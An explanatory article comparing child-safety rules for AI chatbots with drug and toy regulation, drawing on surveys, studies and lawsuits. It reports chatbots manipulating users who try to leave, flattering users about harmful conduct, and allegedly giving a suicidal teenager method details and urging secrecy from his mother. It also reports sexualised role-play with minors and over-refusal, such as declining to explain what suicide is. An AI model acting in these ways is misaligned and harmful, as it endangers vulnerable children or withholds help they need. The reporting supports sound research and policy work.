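# Child safety standards for AI chatbots: testing, age checks and company pledges compared with medicines and toys

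## Chatbots, companions and the children who use them

An AI chatbot is a program that uses a model to generate each reply in ordinary language. The US company OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in late 2022. Within three years most teenagers in the United States were using chatbots, mainly for information and schoolwork, though some also used them for company and advice. This has raised the question of what chatbot companies should have to show about their products' safety for minors (people under 18). A medicine maker must convince a regulator that its product is safe before selling it, and a toy maker must meet a published safety standard. In most places a company can offer a chatbot to children without doing either.

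### How a chatbot produces a reply

When a user sends a message, the program cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and feeds them to the model. The model is a very large set of numbers that its developer has adjusted, using an enormous body of text, until it predicts the next token well. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Nobody wrote the reply beforehand, and normally nobody at the company reads it before the child does. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce an acceptable reply one time and a bad one the next.

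A model trained only to predict text is poor at conversation, so developers train it further. People, or other models, grade sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model's numbers to make highly graded kinds of reply more probable. Most of a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests comes from this stage, but the training does not guarantee that it will decline them. The basic process also does not check sentences against the facts, and many children do not realise this. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's media, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true things from false ones.

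The model is one part of the product. The operator, the company that runs the product, may have licensed the model from someone else and adds at least three things of its own.

The first addition is a set of standing instructions that the program places before every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. They may direct the model to act as a patient maths tutor and avoid romance, or to play a devoted boyfriend with a name and a past.

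The second feature is memory. A model stores nothing from one reply to the next, so the program sends it the conversation so far each time. Many products also save notes about the user and insert them into later conversations, which would otherwise start with no information about the user. These notes let a chatbot ask on Thursday about the quarrel a girl described on Monday.

Operators also run filters, which are separate and usually smaller programs that score the user's message or the draft reply for content such as sexual material or self-harm. If the score passes a threshold, the filter blocks the reply, replaces it with a fixed message or adds a crisis line number. The operator chooses the threshold. A stricter one catches more harmful content but also blocks more reasonable questions, such as a 14-year-old's question about puberty. The term "safeguards" covers all such measures against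 harmful replies, whether they are part of the model's training or added around the model.

Suppose a 14-year-old boy types late at night that he can't sleep and nobody likes him. A homework assistant with plain instructions and no memory will probably offer a few kind sentences and suggest that he talk to someone he trusts. A companion product built on the same model, with a romantic persona and three weeks of notes about him, may well answer in character that *it* likes him, and keep the conversation going. A parent therefore needs to know more about the product than how its model did in safety tests. The operator can also change the product's behaviour in an afternoon by editing the instructions, without changing the model.

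### Four kinds of product

The makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot describe them as tools for tasks. Companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Chai offer friendship, romance or role play. Character.AI is the most popular of these apps among teenagers. Its users create or talk to fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures, according to the researcher Michael Robb. The company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits alleged links between its chatbots and teenagers' suicides.

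A third group is built into social media. Snapchat has My AI, and Meta has added Meta AI to its own apps. Children come across these without looking for a chatbot. Talking toys are dolls or plush animals with a microphone and a speaker, and they typically send the child's speech over the internet to a model. Their users are often too young to be included in any of the surveys below, which start at age eight or later.

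For safety purposes, a companion chatbot is any chatbot that can keep up a relationship-like exchange over many sessions, whether or not its maker markets it as a companion. A general assistant with memory can qualify.

### How many minors use them

The best-sampled figure for American teenagers comes from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its survey panel mainly by random sampling of home addresses. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that 64% of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots. About three in ten used them daily, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly. ChatGPT was the most used, at 59%, compared with 23% for Gemini, 20% for Meta AI and 9% for Character.AI. In Britain, the online-safety organisation Internet Matters also found in 2025 that 64% of children aged 9 to 17 used chatbots, according to The Decoder's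 *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI*.

Newer surveys include younger children. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in early 2026, and *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% had used an AI assistant. The researchers recruited the children through an online panel that parents had joined, so the sample is less reliable than Pew's. The British regulator, Ofcom, reports a lower figure in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), with 56% of those aged 8 to 17 using AI of any kind. The most recent American figures, in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), come from Common Sense Media's research arm and cover use in children's free time.

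| Survey | Place and date | What counted as use | Everyone asked | By age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Sidoti | US, Sept–Oct 2025 | Ever uses a chatbot | 64% (ages 13–17) | 57% at 13–14, 68% at 15–17 |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, Feb–March 2026 | Has used an AI assistant | 78% (ages 10–17) | 64% at 10–12, 86% at 13–15, 89% at 16–17 |
| Common Sense Media | US, March 2026 | Has used a chatbot | 67% (ages 9–17) | 58% at 9–12, 71% at 13–15, 77% at 16–17 |
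| Ofcom | UK, published May 2026 | Uses AI of any kind | 56% (ages 8–17) | 66% at 16–17 |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, published Oct 2026 | Has used AI in free time | 65% (ages 9–17) | 36% at 9, 55% at 11, 73% at 13 |

These rows do not show a trend, because the questions and age ranges differ. Ofcom's figure for all AI is below Internet Matters' figure for chatbots alone a year earlier, and British children have surely not given up chatbots. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives a higher figure, 90%, for some 5,500 American students surveyed by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. That figure also calls for caution, because the charity drew its sample from schools enrolled in its own programmes, and in a July preview of the research The Jed Foundation (2026) had put the use of any type of AI at four in five.

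The figures consistently show that use rises with age and starts early. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but more than a third of American nine-year-olds have used one. Many companion apps set the minimum at 18. Six of the 11 that Herbert and colleagues listed did so in their terms of use, compared with one of nine general assistants (Anthropic's Claude). Among the Australian children, 5% had used a product meant only for adults.

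### What they use them for

Teenagers in Pew's survey mostly used chatbots for information (57%), help with schoolwork (54%) or fun (47%). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Use for schoolwork may have grown since. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) puts it at 70% of the teenagers in a survey published in August.

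Estimates of emotional use vary much more. Ofcom found that 11% of British children had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". In Common Sense Media's March survey, 37% of the children who used AI, or about a third of all children, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The Jed Foundation reported that nearly three in five students had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely. Much of the spread comes from wording, since the Jed question could also cover a stressed student asking for help with algebra. Only 13% of the AI users in the March survey, or about 11% of all children, discussed their feelings with it weekly or more. Most of these figures are consistent with about a third of children having tried it and a tenth doing it regularly, though Pew's 12% looks low for a figure that counts anyone who has ever done so. Most children would still turn to a person first.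 When asked whom they would go to about their feelings, 56% of American children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

Children's reasons for using AI vary with age, as does how much they use it. Among American AI users, 42% of those aged 9 to 12 had sought information or advice about their health or body, compared with 75% of those aged 16 and 17. The shares who had used it to discuss feelings were 29% and 48%. In Australia, the youngest group was the most likely to use a chatbot just to "hang out" or chat about interests (21%, compared with 15% of teenagers).

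Surveys disagree most about how many children use AI companions. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives a far higher figure for American teenagers than the 8% that Herbert and colleagues found among Australian children. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the American survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", so it included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. The Australian researchers classified products by how they were marketed. For dedicated companion apps, 8% is the better guide, and Pew's figure of 9% for Character.AI is similar.

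That small share understates how many children have personal conversations with chatbots. Half of the Australian children who had used a general assistant had used it for something personal, ranging from health advice to role play and flirting. They made up about 39% of all the children surveyed, several times the share who had ever opened a companion app. Children seek advice more on assistants and socialise more on companions, but rules that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of these personal conversations. Personal conversations also tend to start late. Among children who had discussed personal things with ChatGPT, 9% did so from the first use, 34% after a few uses and 35% only after many.

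Some groups of children use companion apps more than others. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, as had 27% of teenagers who were not heterosexual, though the second figure is based on 96 respondents. Among parents whose child had used a companion app, 43% knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant.

### What young people say they gain

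Children mostly say chatbots help them get things done. About a quarter of all the teenagers in Pew's survey called chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, another quarter called them somewhat helpful, and 3% said they were of little or no help. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he has chatbots set him practice questions, and a 17-year-old in Massachusetts said she uses one to put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. The British children in Internet Matters' *Risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go to* liked getting answers and explanations immediately.

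Some of the gains are social or emotional. Among the Australian users, 12% had wanted to ask about something private or embarrassing, and 10% had wanted to talk without being judged. In the 2025 American survey of companions, about two in five teenage users had applied in real life skills they practised with a companion, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Of the Australian users, 75% said the tools had at some point made them feel informed, 62% reassured or proved right, and 45% liked, valued or accepted. But 47% had also felt something negative, most often confusion.

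These benefits are self-reported, and feeling "proved right" is a doubtful benefit if the child was wrong. Teenagers are also less enthusiastic about AI than their heavy use would suggest. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot". Still, the gains are real enough that any safety rule does some harm if it keeps children away from a product that helps them.

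### Three ways to control a risky product, and five questions

Pre-market approval, the usual rule for new medicines, requires a regulator to judge the evidence of safety before a company may sell the product. Testing against a standard, common for toys, requires the product to meet published requirements before sale. Either an independent laboratory confirms that it does (third-party certification), or the maker declares that it does and authorities may check later (self-certification). Liability afterwards lets a company sell without proving anything first, but the company must answer in court if the product injures someone.

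Most countries combine these, so readers can learn little from the labels alone about how well a rule protects a child. Five questions show the differences, and several are harder to answer for chatbots than for medicines or toys.

1. Who must prove safety? A chatbot can have two candidates, the developer of the model and the operator who wrote the instructions. A talking toy adds the toy maker.
2. To what standard? Someone has to decide how many bad replies in how many conversations are tolerable, and whether a reply that suits a user of 17 suits one of 10.
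3. Who does the testing? It could be the company itself, a laboratory that the company pays, a regulator or an outsider with no access beyond an ordinary account.
4. What triggers a new test? A new model is an obvious occasion, but new instructions, a memory feature or a looser filter can change what a child reads just as much.
5. What follows failure? The answer can be a refusal of permission to sell, a recall (removal of a product already on sale until its maker repairs, redesigns or abandons it), a fine, a lawsuit or only bad publicity.

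## How chatbots can harm children, and how strong the evidence is

*Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies 84 ways chatbots and similar tools can harm young people, from breaching their privacy to encouraging self-harm. It draws on 344 chat logs supplied by 11 participants, 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, and 153 reported incidents. These sources can't show how common each harm is, because 11 participants are too few and incident databases include only cases where something went wrong. Five of the routes to harm need a closer look because they follow from how chatbots work and because lawsuits or experiments have produced some evidence about each.

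### Safeguards that weaken over long conversations

In the first few messages of a chat, the operator's instructions make up much of the text the model works from. Several hundred messages later, nearly all of that text is the conversation itself, and the model is probably more likely to continue its mood and story than to break off and suggest a doctor. Filters that score one message at a time can also miss a danger that a child reveals over a week, in remarks that each look harmless.

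*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), found that chatbots have become much better at handling explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, but do worse when the signs are indirect or scattered over many messages. According to the review, teenagers tend to disclose suicidal thoughts in these less explicit ways. In one of the studies reviewed, unsafe content increased as the conversation went on. Most of the others used a single message written by a researcher, so the evidence is weakest for long conversations.

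The best record of real long conversations is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About four-fifths of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

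That 10% amounts to about seven messages, from people who came forward because their chats had gone badly. It shouldn't be used as a failure rate for ordinary users, but it shows that such replies occur outside the laboratory. The wider problem persists in newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots using transcripts from 18 people with similar experiences, and the chatbots still produced the kinds of reply associated with delusional conversations.

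### Agreement with harmful ideas

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. It comes partly from training, because the people who grade sample replies like ones that agree with them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy as the share of approving replies among those that explicitly approved or disapproved of something the user had done or planned to do. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, the chatbots approved 49% more often than people did. They approved in 47% of cases when the user described harmful conduct such as deceit or forgery, and sided with the user in 51% of cases drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The human figure for the Reddit cases was zero because the researchers had chosen posts in which the forum had condemned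 the poster.

The same team then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imaginary quarrels. Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more inclined to use the chatbot again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not change its effect on their judgement.

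This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the five routes, but the only outcome was an attitude to a quarrel, measured minutes later. A chatbot that agrees with a 13-year-old that nobody would miss her presumably does more damage than one that takes her side against a flatmate, but no ethics board would approve an experiment to test this.

### Sexualised role-play

Operators of companion apps often instruct the model to play a character, and many users want a romance. The model continues whatever scene the conversation has set up. It cannot see who is typing, so a 14-year-old may get the same scene as an adult unless the operator has established the user's age and acted on it.

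Users often start romantic conversations with chatbots, and the chatbots' replies then add to the romance. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. It was also 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. As far as anyone knows, those users were adults. In a study of young people, Yu and colleagues found sexually explicit chatbot output in all three of their sources: chat logs, Reddit posts and incident reports.

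This is all evidence of exposure, and none of these researchers measured how sexual role-play with a chatbot affects a child afterwards. That missing evidence matters less here than for the other routes of harm, because in many countries an adult who sent the same messages to a 14-year-old would be committing a crime, and the prosecutor would not have to prove lasting damage.

### Attachment, and apps that discourage leaving

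Several ordinary chatbot features encourage attachment: saved details of the user's life, a persona that claims to have feelings, and availability at any hour. The clearest evidence concerns what happens when a user tries to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A program using GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, said goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative. Typical manipulative replies were complaints that the user was leaving too soon, pleas not to be abandoned, or hints that the chatbot had something more to reveal. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were judged manipulative: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika,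 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for mental wellness, produced none.

Flourish's result shows that companies can avoid these replies. It doesn't prove that the other five wrote them on purpose, since a model trained on human dialogue could produce a hurt reply to a goodbye without being told to.

The researchers also tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly assigned its reply. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after a neutral farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after a hint that there was one more thing to say. Curiosity helped explain the extra time after that hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time, and enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of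 the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to go.

Eighty extra seconds will not hurt anyone, but a child who encounters the same tactic every night at bedtime might be harmed. The experiment did not test this, because it covered only a single conversation with an adult.

### Displacement of friendships

Chatbots may take up time that children would otherwise spend with friends. They may also help with friendships, if a shy teenager rehearses a difficult conversation with one and then has it. Researchers have looked for both effects mainly in adults.

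*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy or intimate use reported slightly lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being at the start. Spending less time with other people accounted for most of the link. Each standard deviation increase in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation of time with other people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an effect of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in one person.

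Chatbots may not have caused even that small effect. The researchers asked participants how much time they spent with other people only in the second survey, so people who were already isolated may have chatted more with chatbots. The researchers also lost 63% of the participants, mostly because those people had left the website used to recruit them.

A randomised trial can test whether heavy chatbot use causes harm if researchers randomly assign how much each person uses the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or free topics. Those who used the chatbot longest ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and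 less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so this finding is only a correlation.

The factors the team did randomise had small, mixed effects. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot. Across all participants, loneliness and time with other people both fell a little. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. Four of the 11 authors worked for OpenAI.

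*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another trial, this one with a comparison group. Every day for 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Researchers found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or in relationships with other people, and the word games proved more habit-forming. On this evidence, chatbots do not displace friendships much for the average adult. A few people could still withdraw badly without changing the average much. According to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, dependency and displacement have been documented in some groups, but researchers have not yet measured how much chatbots cause them across the population.

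### The Setzer and Raine cases

Two deaths have shaped public debate more than any of these studies. Most public information about the chatbot conversations comes from the families' lawyers, and the details below are allegations unless marked otherwise.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of using Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google. The complaint, filed by the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024), includes claims of product liability, negligence and wrongful death. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* reported allegations that the boy had highly sexualised conversations with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. According to the complaint, as described in ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself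 after talking to a chatbot*, within four or five months he had become withdrawn and sleep-deprived and had left his school's basketball team.

Tech Justice Law, which represents the parents, alleges that a persona urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding other women. It also alleges that no effective safeguard operated when he expressed suicidal thoughts, that the chatbot repeatedly brought the conversation back to suicide, and that he died just after a persona told him to "come home" to her. Both companies denied that the claims had any legal basis, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and Character Technologies argued that the conversations were protected speech. A judge let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations are true.

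Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it within months. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which quotes at length from his chat history, his parents' lawyers allege that the chatbot gave him detailed information about methods of suicide, advised him against opening up to his mother, and offered to help him write a note to his parents. It sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, according to Fortune (2025).

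The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in Raine's conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March, Raine was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The lawyers also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to stay in the conversation. In a public statement quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, OpenAI acknowledged moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". OpenAI was describing its product in general, not admitting that it caused Raine's death.

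Chat logs can settle allegations about what the messages contained, and company documents can settle those about the model's instructions. The companies' motives are harder to establish. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) accused chatbot companies of having "intentionally designed" their products to hook children, but memory and a warm tone also please users who come to no harm, so these features alone don't prove that intent. The hardest question is whether the conversations caused the deaths.

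### What a case can show about cause

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and it can also show the order of events and which safeguards operated. If the Raine logs are as the lawyers describe, a widely used product gave a suicidal 16-year-old information about methods and advised him to keep his pain from his mother. That is a serious failure whether or not it changed the outcome.

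Raine's messages cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. He wrote about self-harm more as his use increased, which could mean that the chatbot deepened his distress or that growing distress led him to use it more. According to the complaint, he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, some years before ChatGPT existed. If so, the chatbot did not start his suicidal thoughts, though it may have worsened them or closed off a way of getting help.

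Individual cases also can't show how common the harm is. About two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, so many teenagers who die by suicide will have used one, even if chatbots have no effect on suicide risk. Lawsuits also leave out the cases where a chatbot helped, for example by persuading a child to wake a parent.

### The evidence of benefit

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion app Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers had not asked about this, so the survey is less likely to have suggested the answer. Half of the students described Replika as a friend or companion, and 18% described something like therapy. Twenty-three percent said it had encouraged contact with other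 people, 8% said it had replaced some of that contact, and the rest did not say.

These answers call for the same caution as the lawsuits. The students judged for themselves what would have happened without Replika, and the survey had no comparison group. It also excluded people who had stopped using the app within a month, perhaps because it upset them. Because only living users could respond, the survey could record suicides that Replika may have prevented but not any it may have hastened. Replika was also different in late 2021, when clinical psychologists had written some of its dialogue and certain keywords immediately triggered a referral to a crisis line.

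The evidence is better for chatbots built as treatment. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. The trial is weak evidence about Character.AI or ChatGPT, which weren't designed as treatment. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with companion chatbots relieved loneliness, largely because users felt heard. The same kind of app can also make it hard for people to leave.

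These possible benefits complicate the case for strict safeguards. Ending every difficult conversation with a crisis line number may protect the company more than the child. Zuromski and colleagues describe chatbots that refused even to explain what suicide is. They also cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

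### From adults to children

Almost everything that researchers have measured about effects on users comes from adults.

| Study | Design | People | Ages | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Three randomised experiments | 2,405 | Mean 38 | Short-term effect of sycophancy on attitudes |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Randomised experiment on goodbyes | 1,161 | Mean 42 | Short-term effect on staying in a chat |
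| Fang and colleagues | Four-week randomised trial | 981 | Mean 40 | Differences between types of chatbot use, not the effect of using one at all |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys a year apart | 439 | 18–66 | Links over time, with cause uncertain |
| Maples and colleagues | One survey | 1,006 | 18 and over | What continuing users believe |
| Moore and colleagues | Chat logs | 19 | 30–55 for the four who gave details | What happened in some harmful conversations |
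| Yu and colleagues | Chat logs, posts and incidents | 11 supplied logs | Recruited at 13–25 | Which kinds of risk occur |

The effects could be larger in adolescents. Zuromski and colleagues point out that adolescents are more sensitive to rewards than adults, need more social approval and worry more about how others judge them, so a chatbot that always approves would appeal to them strongly. Younger children are also less likely to know that a confident reply can be false. But most children see classmates and family every day, whether they want to or not, which may protect them from the isolation an adult living alone could experience. The adult results cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

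The amount of use also differs. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Raine's alleged 3.7 hours a day was about eight times that maximum. Parents could learn very little about a teenager in crisis from a trial of light use by adults, most of them in stable circumstances, even if it found no harm.

Only research that follows young users over time could close this gap. An August 2026 review by Zuromski and colleagues found no such study of how chatbots affect suicide risk, help-seeking or treatment use. The companies already hold much of the necessary data, including chat logs, hours of use and self-harm flags. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

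## How medicines and toys are cleared for children

For most of the twentieth century, evidence about medicines came mainly from adults, as it does in chatbot research now. Regulators now make many drug companies study children too, though often years after approving the drug for adults. They also require proof that a medicine works. Toy makers have much less to prove, and in the European Union they can usually declare a toy safe themselves.

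### Two disasters that changed drug law

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely for some time as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. As Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and shipped it across the country. It did not test the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to.

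The liquid killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Many of the children had only had sore throats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, could legally seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six had caused all the deaths. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

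The Act gave FDA 60 days to object to an application, and if its reviewers missed the deadline, the drug could go on sale anyway. In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, one of only 11 reviewers, some of them part-time. She asked for better evidence. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she did not necessarily think the drug was dangerous at that point, but Merrell hadn't shown that it was safe.

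Thalidomide turned out to cause severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. FDA cites an estimate of more than 10,000 affected children in 46 countries. In the United States, where Merrell had given samples to doctors but never won approval, FDA identified 17 cases. A list of known hazards would not have stopped the drug, because companies did not routinely test medicines for harm to unborn children at the time. Kelsey stopped it because the company had to persuade her that it was safe and had not done so.

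In October 1962, Congress amended the law so that companies must wait for FDA's approval before selling a new drug, however long the agency takes. The amendments also require companies to prove that a drug works, using well-controlled studies whose participants have given informed consent, and to report serious side effects after sale, as FDA explains in its history of the law.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

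A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, largely to learn how toxic it is and at what dose. Before giving the drug to people, the company must send FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. FDA has 30 days to review these and can put the trial on hold if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk.

Trials in people then run in three phases. The sizes and lengths below come from FDA's *Step 3*, which also estimates how many drugs get through each phase. The last column gives a second estimate, for 2014 to 2023, from *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* by Norstella, a company that sells data to the drug industry.

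| Stage | People | Length | Main purpose | Share that pass (FDA) | Share that pass (Norstella) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Find out whether the drug works, and collect most of the safety data | 25–30% | 55% |
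| FDA review | – | – | Judge the evidence | – | 92% |

The two sets of rates differ on which phase stops the most drugs, but both imply that only about one in 15 drugs entering human trials reaches patients. Many of the others weren't dangerous but didn't work well enough or were dropped by companies for commercial reasons. The FDA rejects few applications, mainly because companies abandon weak drugs before applying.

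The drug company designs and pays for pediatric trials, and FDA's physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists then examine the results. FDA does not run the trials itself, although Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, writes that the agency "tests pediatric drugs". The company therefore has obvious opportunities to make its product look better than it is. FDA's main protection is that it sees the trial plans in advance and can refuse approval if the data don't convince it.

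For decades, the FDA generally wanted two large controlled trials. In February 2026 it made one trial the default, BioPharma Dive reported, and its leaders argued that modern methods let companies concentrate on a single good trial. *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that Congress had allowed this since 1997 if the company had other evidence to confirm the result. The quality of that other evidence matters a lot because, by the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1-in-40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial but only a 1-in-1,600 chance in two.

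An approval covers particular uses, doses and age groups, which the company must state in the drug's official labelling. Doctors can still legally prescribe the drug for other uses or for younger patients. This is called off-label prescribing, and it is often sensible.

Monitoring continues after a medicine goes on sale because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. Companies must therefore report serious side effects, and some run further studies with several thousand patients. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that 71 (32%) later had a significant safety problem. Most of these problems led to a new warning, and companies withdrew only three of the drugs for safety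 reasons.

### Why trials left children out, and how the law changed

Researchers had understandable reasons for avoiding drug trials in children. A young child can't consent to a risk, and parents may not want to accept one on the child's behalf. Seriously ill children are also few, and they differ so much that a newborn and a 15-year-old may need separate studies. Companies could expect little extra revenue from these studies when most of their patients were adults.

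So doctors gave children smaller doses of adult medicines, although a child's body can process a drug quite differently. They were in effect experimenting on one child at a time, usually without recording the results in a way that could help others. Before 1997, more than 80% of approved drugs had no information specific to children in their labelling, according to FDA's *Historic milestone* (2022).

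That year Congress began to reward companies for paediatric research. A company that carries out studies requested by FDA gets six more months of protection from competitors, though it can decline the request. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act renewed the scheme in 2002. FDA tried to make studies compulsory with a rule in 1998, but a court held in 2002 that the agency lacked the authority. Congress gave the agency that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003.

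The 2003 Act applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of giving the drug (Karst, 2026, *The Dark Side of PREA*). Turning a tablet into a liquid, as Massengill did, now counts as a new dosage form. FDA can waive the studies where they would be pointless or impractical. Most drugs for rare diseases are exempt, which leaves a large gap. At FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), Anjali Deshmukh of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that 52% of the new drugs approved in 2024 were officially for rare diseases, and that at least half of such diseases occur in children.

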